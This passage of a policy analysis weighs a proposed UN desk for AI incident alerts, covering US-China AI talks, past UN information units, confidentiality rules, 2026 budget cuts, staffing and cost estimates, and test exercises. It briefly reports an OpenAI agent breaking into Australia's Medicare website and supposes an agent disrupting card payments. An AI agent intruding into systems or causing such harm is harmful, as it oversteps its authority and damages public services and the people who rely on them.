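Fu's position is more compatible with a UN desk. On 28 September a journalist asked China's foreign ministry whether the country's new AI dialogue with the United States would be enough for global governance. The spokesman replied that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But general support for the UN commits China to little. Promising to call a UN desk at night about a fault in a Chinese company's model would be a bigger commitment,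 and neither statement, as reported, includes such a promise.

On 24 November, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to verify risks, and a multilateral framework for AI risk management with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to build this cooperation through two existing bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Dialogue gives every country a voice and the Panel gives them all the same evidence, but neither is set up to take emergency alerts.

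His framework could eventually include a duty to report incidents. But it also includes the kind of international oversight that Washington opposes, so a desk proposed as part of the framework might fail with it. Supporters would probably do better to propose the desk separately, as a telephone service with no powers.

AI executives sounded keener on cooperation than the White House did. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council on 23 September that no leader, company or nation could manage AI alone. Altman said that San Francisco laboratories should not make the most important decisions by themselves, but neither remark commits a company to notifying anyone.

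While the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York about the Medicare intrusion, four days after his office learned of it. The website was already offline, so the delay probably did little harm. But if OpenAI's agent had still been breaking into other countries' health websites, their governments might have learned of the danger from the news.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

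On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", for AI, and says another round of talks will take place by November, where the Chinese text says in November.

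The channel grew out of trade negotiations. The two countries held their first AI dialogue during economic and trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as reported in Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

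Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement could matter a great deal in a war, but it does not specify whom a cyber agency should call about a faulty AI agent.

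The two governments set the second round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news group United Daily News. In the days before that meeting, little had been made public about the channel beyond an agreement to create it.

### Would the channel replace a UN desk?

There is a good argument that a direct line between two governments would do the most important part of a UN desk's job. The governments on that line are best placed to make most frontier AI companies investigate an incident or shut something down. Two governments can also agree on secrecy more easily than 193. And if one of them mistook an accident for an attack by the other, a direct call would probably clear it up faster than a message through the UN.

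But the channel would have been little help in either of the real incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the other victim was an Australian agency. In the payments case, if the developer were American, the US government might warn China before anyone warned the three countries whose payments were failing.

Smaller states would probably lose most. Willmot found that the United States, Britain and France relied on each other and their own intelligence networks for reliable news, whereas the Security Council's ten elected members depended heavily on the Secretariat because most had no such networks. Most other UN members are in the same position and also lack access to the Council's channels.

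A channel that grew out of trade talks may also stop working when trade relations worsen. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Hotlines have failed before when relations were tense. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

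The two arrangements could work together. The United States and China could exchange the details of an incident directly and send the UN desk a short warning if it threatened other countries. Neither government has publicly offered to do this, and the other 191 UN members would still depend on their goodwill, but either government could warn all of them with one call to the desk.

### Why governments kept the Secretariat short of information

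The UN's second Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, considered it a "serious handicap" that the organisation had no system for keeping itself informed, but he refused to create a permanent intelligence unit because he thought the UN must have "clean hands". Willmot shows that Hammarskjöld's successors had trouble even with much milder arrangements.

The research and information office set up in 1987 ran into political difficulties, and other departments refused to share what they knew. The next Secretary-General closed it in 1992 and divided its functions between the political and humanitarian departments.

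In 2000, after the UN's failures in Rwanda and Srebrenica, the Brahimi report proposed an analysis unit made up mostly of analysts and planners the UN already had. The Security Council agreed that the Secretariat needed to get better at gathering and analysing information, and Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, reduced the size of the unit. But member states still feared a prying UN and stopped the unit by not paying for it. A resolution in favour of AI alerts would therefore not guarantee that the same governments would support a desk once its details were on the table.

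A smaller dispute from the 1990s is more relevant to finding AI specialists. American, British, French and Russian military intelligence lent officers for free to a research unit in the Situation Center. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, objected that only wealthy countries could lend staff this way. The UN ended the practice in the late 1990s, and the unit closed with it. If a few rich countries' AI institutes lent the Watch Room its on-call specialists, many of the same governments might object again.

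Member states were happier with ReliefWeb, which OCHA set up in 1996 to share humanitarian reports and maps from many sources. The General Assembly endorsed it twice, and it was still doing well twenty years later. ReliefWeb collects material that others have written and makes it easy to find, so it is much closer to a relay than an intelligence service.

### Whether taking calls raises the same fear

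Willmot cites three explanations that Micah Zenko and Rebecca Friedman gave for states' resistance to a UN system for predicting conflicts. States dislike outsiders monitoring what happens on their territory. They worry that a prediction might come true by emboldening the parties to a conflict. They also fear the economic damage of appearing on a watch list.

A desk that only takes calls avoids most of the first problem, since its staff learn only what callers choose to tell them. But callers may report on other countries. In the payments case, three governments would be reporting on an AI agent from a foreign company, and that company's government might feel that its neighbours were monitoring it with the UN's help.

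The other two fears apply to alerts almost unchanged. News that card payments were failing in three countries could send people to cash machines in a fourth country where cards still worked. A company named in a message to 193 governments could lose customers within hours, even if a thief turned out to have caused the trouble.

The fear would also grow as the desk took on more work. The Watch Room's log of calls would be as useful to an intelligence officer as to the Watch Room's own analysts. If staff also searched public posts for unexplained outages, they would be gathering information that no government had given them, which is collection in the ordinary sense.

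The desk could start cautiously by relaying messages, deleting its records after a fixed period and letting each government see the entries that concern it. Analysts would then miss some patterns, particularly those that develop slowly, but more governments might agree to take part. Willmot found that the word "intelligence" had put governments off proposals that involved nothing secret, so "incident relay" would probably be a safer name for the desk than "AI early warning".

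An AI desk that relied entirely on callers would be vulnerable to a government that was confident but wrong. Simon Chesterman, who now wants an international AI agency, once warned that without its own system the UN would depend on what member states' intelligence services told it. His example was the evidence of Iraqi weapons that the United States presented to the Security Council in 2003.

### Keeping a notification secret

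Even a government with no objection to the desk would want to know who would read its message. Under the Secretary-General's 2007 rules, Secretariat staff mark a document "confidential" if disclosing it could damage the UN's work, and "strictly confidential" if the damage could be exceptionally grave. The rules also treat as sensitive anything an outsider sends in the expectation of confidentiality, and commercial information that could harm somebody's financial interests if disclosed, so on paper they protect a company's trade secrets.

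The UN could offer companies a protection that most national agencies cannot. Its documents are inviolable under a 1946 convention, so a court could not simply order it to hand over a company's notification. This would give the company's lawyers only limited comfort, because a court could still order the company to produce its own copy.

Rules would not stop hackers from stealing information held by a UN desk. In 2019 intruders broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna. The UN did not announce the break-in, and the public learned of it in January 2020 after journalists obtained an internal report. A government or company deciding whether to send technical secrets to a UN desk in New York could reasonably worry about both the break-in and the leak.

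The most dangerous information in a notification would usually be a weakness that nobody had fixed yet. In the payments case, for example, a simple trick might let anyone copy the AI agent's credentials. If a description of the trick were sent to 193 governments, it would reach several that run hacking units and probably some with careless officials. A criminal might then learn the trick before every bank had protected itself.

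A first alert that gave only the symptoms, precautions and the agent's name would avoid much of this risk. Banks could check that night whether the agent had changed their routing rules, and they would not need to know how anyone had copied its credentials to do so.

The message could also include a short reliability grade. Willmot describes a common system in which analysts give the source a letter from A to F and the information a number from 1 to 6. A possibly true report from a usually reliable agency would be graded C3. Recipients could then see that the Watch Room knew who had called but could not vouch for what the caller said.

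Senders could decide who receives the details. National computer emergency response teams already label messages with colours, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The cyber agency in the payments case could mark its technical notes red and its short warning for wide circulation. A company could send its notes to its own regulator, which would remove trade secrets before anything went to the UN.

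If senders could restrict everything, though, an embarrassed government could mark its whole report red and leave its neighbours uninformed. That would defeat an automatic rule for passing on serious notifications. One compromise would let senders restrict the technical details but not the basic facts of what had failed and where. Governments would have to accept this before they joined, and some would probably stay out because of it.

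## Staffing, cost and the effect of the UN budget cuts

Even if governments agreed to call a UN desk, it would need funding for staff. The UN cut its budget and staff sharply for 2026, and the offices most likely to run an AI desk were among those facing cuts.

### The cuts behind the 2026 budget

In September 2025 Guterres asked the General Assembly to cut the regular budget, which all member states pay into, by 15.1 per cent and the number of posts by 18.8 per cent. His request, the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), would leave $3.24 billion and 11,594 posts. He also proposed cutting the support account, a separate fund for headquarters staff who back up peacekeeping missions, by 11.2 per cent.

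Fewer people would leave than these figures suggest, because 58 per cent of the professional posts and 49 per cent of the support posts that he wanted to abolish on the regular budget were already vacant. But Camelli (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80*, a brief for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, points out that a post may be vacant because an office is short of money, and that abolishing it may make the office's work even harder. If the vacant post is on a desk that works in shifts, colleagues are probably already covering its night shifts.

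The Assembly's budget advisers endorsed nearly all of the plan. Camelli puts the cuts they accepted at about $576 million and more than 2,600 posts, and their own net changes at less than $5 million. Their 700-page report came out in late November, leaving governments about a month to agree on a budget. At the end of December the Assembly approved about $3.45 billion for 2026. This total is not directly comparable with Guterres's figure, which did not yet include adjustments for inflation and exchange rates, so the higher approved total does not mean that governments reversed the cuts.

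### What happened to the offices that might take AI alerts

The figures for each office are the ones Guterres proposed, and the Assembly may have changed some of them:

| Office | Source of money | Posts in 2025 | Proposed for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secretary-General's Executive Office** | Regular budget | 92 | 68 |
| **Department of Peace Operations** | Support account | 472 | 398 |
| **OCHA** | Regular budget | 71 | 61 |
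| **ODA** | Regular budget | 73 | 58 |

Seventeen of these posts would move to a shared administrative service, and the UN would abolish most of the others.

There appears to be no public count of UNOCC's posts before or after the cuts. Willmot's 2017 figure of about thirty staff may be the latest. The centre is hard to find in the budget because several departments lend it staff. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) puts the Peacekeeping Situation Centre, one of UNOCC's two original desks, in the office that the political and peacekeeping departments share. The United Nations' staff page *Office of the Director for Coordination and Shared Services* lists UNOCC's director there too. Under the September plan, the office would have 68 posts, 49 of them paid from the support account, but these also cover public communications, records and support for mission leaders.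 The plan lists the office among those losing posts but does not give UNOCC's share.

The Department of Peace Operations planned its deepest cuts among junior staff. On the support account, its most junior professional posts would fall from eight to four and posts one grade higher from 106 to 87, while all five of its most senior director posts would stay. The UN has recruited for a Watch Room post at the lowest of these grades. The department could have spared the Watch Room, but it had fewer junior officers left for night shifts.

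UNOCC's place in the Executive Office is also less secure. Guterres proposed using voluntary donations to fund the post of Under-Secretary-General for Policy from April 2026. UNOCC reports to that official on matters other than peacekeeping. The arrangement lasts only until Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor will have to find new money for the post or give its duties to somebody else, so anyone who wants the Watch Room to take AI alerts may not know whom to ask.

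OCHA's regular budget would fall from $18.6 million to $15.7 million. Donors pay for most of its staff, so the office is larger than that budget suggests. In April 2025, OCHA's head, Tom Fletcher, told staff that he planned to cut the workforce from about 2,600 to about 2,100. To save money, OCHA also planned to update its less urgent maps, guides and datasets less often, and to do more of the updating after a disaster or an escalation in fighting. This is sensible for maps, but a list of AI contacts has to be correct before an emergency, so somebody has to check it even in quiet months.

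ODA, which manages the cyber contact directory, dropped two new posts it had planned for 2026. They were meant to address risks from rapid scientific and technological advances and from weapons of mass destruction.

The United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)* lists a separate 2027 proposal for each part of the organisation. The Assembly usually settles the budget in late December, so staffing for 2027 was still undecided in November 2026. Some changes were already planned, including moving the administration of OCHA and the Department of Safety and Security into the shared service. Camelli criticises the budget advisers for setting no baseline for further restructuring in 2027 and 2028. Planning even two years ahead would therefore be hard for a desk that relied on borrowed staff.

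### Five or six people for one chair

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one officer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. If each officer misses 30 of the year's 260 working days for annual leave, ten for public holidays, five for sickness and five for training, they are available for 210. The desk therefore needs 4.2 × 260 ÷ 210 = 5.2 people.

Five officers would therefore be slightly too few, and one resignation would leave regular gaps at night. Six would have some time to update the contact list and prepare exercises. The UN already expects a peacekeeping mission to have at least six duty officers for the same reason.

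### The price of three designs

The UN could add AI alerts to the Watch Room's existing work, with a written protocol, a checklist and outside specialists on call. It could pay for an extra seat there, staffed at all hours by officers trained in AI incidents. Or it could build a separate centre with two seats and its own technical team.

The support account gives a rough price for staff. Its 2025/26 budget allowed $109.9 million for the Department of Peace Operations' 472 posts, or about $233,000 each. This average is probably high for a junior duty officer and low for a senior engineer. The comparison below rounds it to $230,000 and makes these assumptions:

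- An outside specialist receives $300 for each 24 hours on call and $200 for each hour of work.
- The desk gets 200 notifications a year, the number used earlier to illustrate false alarms. Generalists call a specialist about half of them and AI-trained officers about a quarter, for three hours each time.
- The centre has 12 duty officers, eight technical staff who take turns on call, and three managers and assistants. Premises and equipment add 20 per cent to its staff costs.

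| Yearly cost | Protocol and on-call specialists | AI seat in the Watch Room | Separate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UN staff** | 1 coordinator: $230,000 | 6 officers: $1.38 million | 23 people: $5.29 million |
| **Specialists on call** | 2 at all times: $219,000 | 1 at all times: $110,000 | Included in staff |
| **Specialists' working hours** | $60,000 | $30,000 | Included in staff |
| **Premises and equipment** | Uses the Watch Room's | Uses the Watch Room's | $1.06 million |
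| **Training and exercises** | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$0.61 million** | **$1.62 million** | **$6.45 million** |

The totals could easily be wrong by a third, but their order is unlikely to change. If specialists charged twice as much, the protocol would still cost only about $0.9 million. Filling the AI seat with assistants would cost about $1 million, since the September plan implies that an assistant's post costs about $133,000 a year. The centre's staff of 23 is smaller than the IAEA emergency centre's 29 permanent experts, so a real centre might well cost more.

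None of these sums is large for the UN as a whole. The separate centre would take about 0.2 per cent of the budget that Guterres proposed, but the same money is about 41 per cent of what OCHA would receive from the regular budget. Even the AI seat would need six posts when OCHA was giving up ten. A draft budget resolution from the UN General Assembly (2026) reaffirms that the Assembly approves posts, so new permanent posts would have to compete with those it had just abolished. A donor could pay instead, but a desk that depended on one rich government might lose the trust of other governments.

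The protocol would cost even less, about $330,000 a year, if national AI institutes lent their specialists for free. But members of the Non-Aligned Movement objected to the same kind of arrangement for military officers in the 1990s, so paying for specialists from a wide range of countries is probably worth the additional $280,000.

An on-call contract would also be cheaper to end than a desk with its own staff, because it can simply expire. The UN expects to pay an average of about $250,000 for each professional whose post it abolishes, which covers severance, unused leave, moving costs and salary until the person leaves. Recent recruits would probably cost less, but closing a six-person desk could still cost much of what it takes to run one for a year.

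A protocol would also use Watch Room time, which isn't included in the table's costs. If each of the 200 notifications took two hours, they would take 400 hours a year, or about 5 per cent of the time that one seat is staffed. Many calls would be shorter, but a real emergency could occupy an officer for a whole shift.

### Whether a busy desk would notice an AI alert

That 5 per cent is also the best argument for sharing a desk. An officer who handled only AI alerts would spend about 95 per cent of the time waiting for a call. The UN would struggle to defend the post at the next round of cuts, and the officer might be out of practice when an emergency came. Watch Room officers stay in practice through their ordinary work.

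However, an average is a poor guide to the worst night. As the desk shrinks, it may have one officer where it used to have two, and wars and disasters will keep that officer busy. The desk also prepares regular written reports and, according to the United Nations (2026), twice-weekly briefings for peacekeeping directors. A government that called about failing card payments at 6 a.m. New York time would reach officers at one of their busiest times, when they are working on the early updates.

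Relief workers are already choosing between emergencies. AP (2025) reported that OCHA was seeking $33 billion for aid in 2026 after receiving only $15 billion in 2025, when support fell to its lowest level in a decade. The *2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* describes "excruciating decisions" about which people and places to help first. OCHA gives priority to those in the most urgent distress, which is right for food and medicine. But a duty officer who ranked AI alerts the same way would put a near miss with no victims last, even though it might give other countries the most time to act.

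Suppose that a war or disaster fully occupies the desk 10 per cent of the time, and that four of the 200 notifications are real AI emergencies. If the timing were random, a real one would arrive while the desk was fully occupied about twice in five years. But an AI emergency could itself add to the desk's work. In the payments case, UN security officers would be reporting that staff could not buy medicine, and aid agencies would be asking about their suppliers, while the cyber agency was trying to get through. An attacker could also choose a night when the UN was already busy.

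A separate AI seat would solve only part of this problem. During a large war, the head of the Watch Room would be tempted to give the AI officer other work if that officer seemed idle. When money ran short, the UN might leave the post vacant, and the next budget review might count the vacancy as a saving. A generalist could then end up answering an AI emergency call even though the UN had funded an AI seat.

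Even a separate centre would compete for senior officials' attention. Guterres proposed merging two senior regional posts so that one Assistant Secretary-General would cover Asia and the Pacific, the Middle East, Europe and the Americas. If the centre called that person about an incident at an American or Chinese AI company, the call might compete with news of a war in the Middle East. This would matter less for relaying a warning, because a duty officer with permission to send it wouldn't need to contact anyone so senior.

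These figures favor starting with a shared desk. The reply shows that the protocol needs a deadline and a backup, such as a rule that sends the call to OCHA's duty officer if the Watch Room has not acted within 15 minutes. Neither side has published evidence on how people behave under pressure, and either could be wrong about it.

### What exercises could show

The UN could test both claims for much less than the cost of a new seat. Twice a month, someone could phone the Watch Room about an invented AI incident without warning the shift. Half the calls would come at quiet times and half during a simulated crisis or the morning rush. The organisers would record how long the officer took to call back, reach a specialist and send the first alert. A supervisor who knew about the test could stop it if a real emergency began.

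Sharing the desk would look safe if the first alert took ten minutes on quiet nights and twelve on busy ones, but if it took two hours on busy nights, the UN would have good reason to pay for another seat. The organisers should also time the desk's ordinary Flash Reports during the tests, because AI calls could just as easily delay news of an attack on peacekeepers.

Two dozen tests a year would expose a large weakness but could miss a small one. Even if the desk passed all 24, we could not rule out a true failure rate of just over one in ten with the usual 95 per cent confidence. Officers would also learn to expect the calls, so they might respond faster in tests without becoming any faster in a real emergency. The organisers could make the tests harder by starting with a vague report of a payments failure and mentioning the AI agent only if the officer asked about the cause.

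The Watch Room could use the same calls to compare the designs. It could rely on the checklist and on-call specialists for six months, then have borrowed AI-trained officers sit at the desk for the next six. If the borrowed officers sent better alerts or sent them much sooner, that would help to justify the extra $1 million a year. But an exercise can't fully reproduce the pressure on an official deciding whether to name a real company from a powerful country, so good results would be stronger evidence of the desk's speed than of its officials' willingness to name the company in a real emergency.
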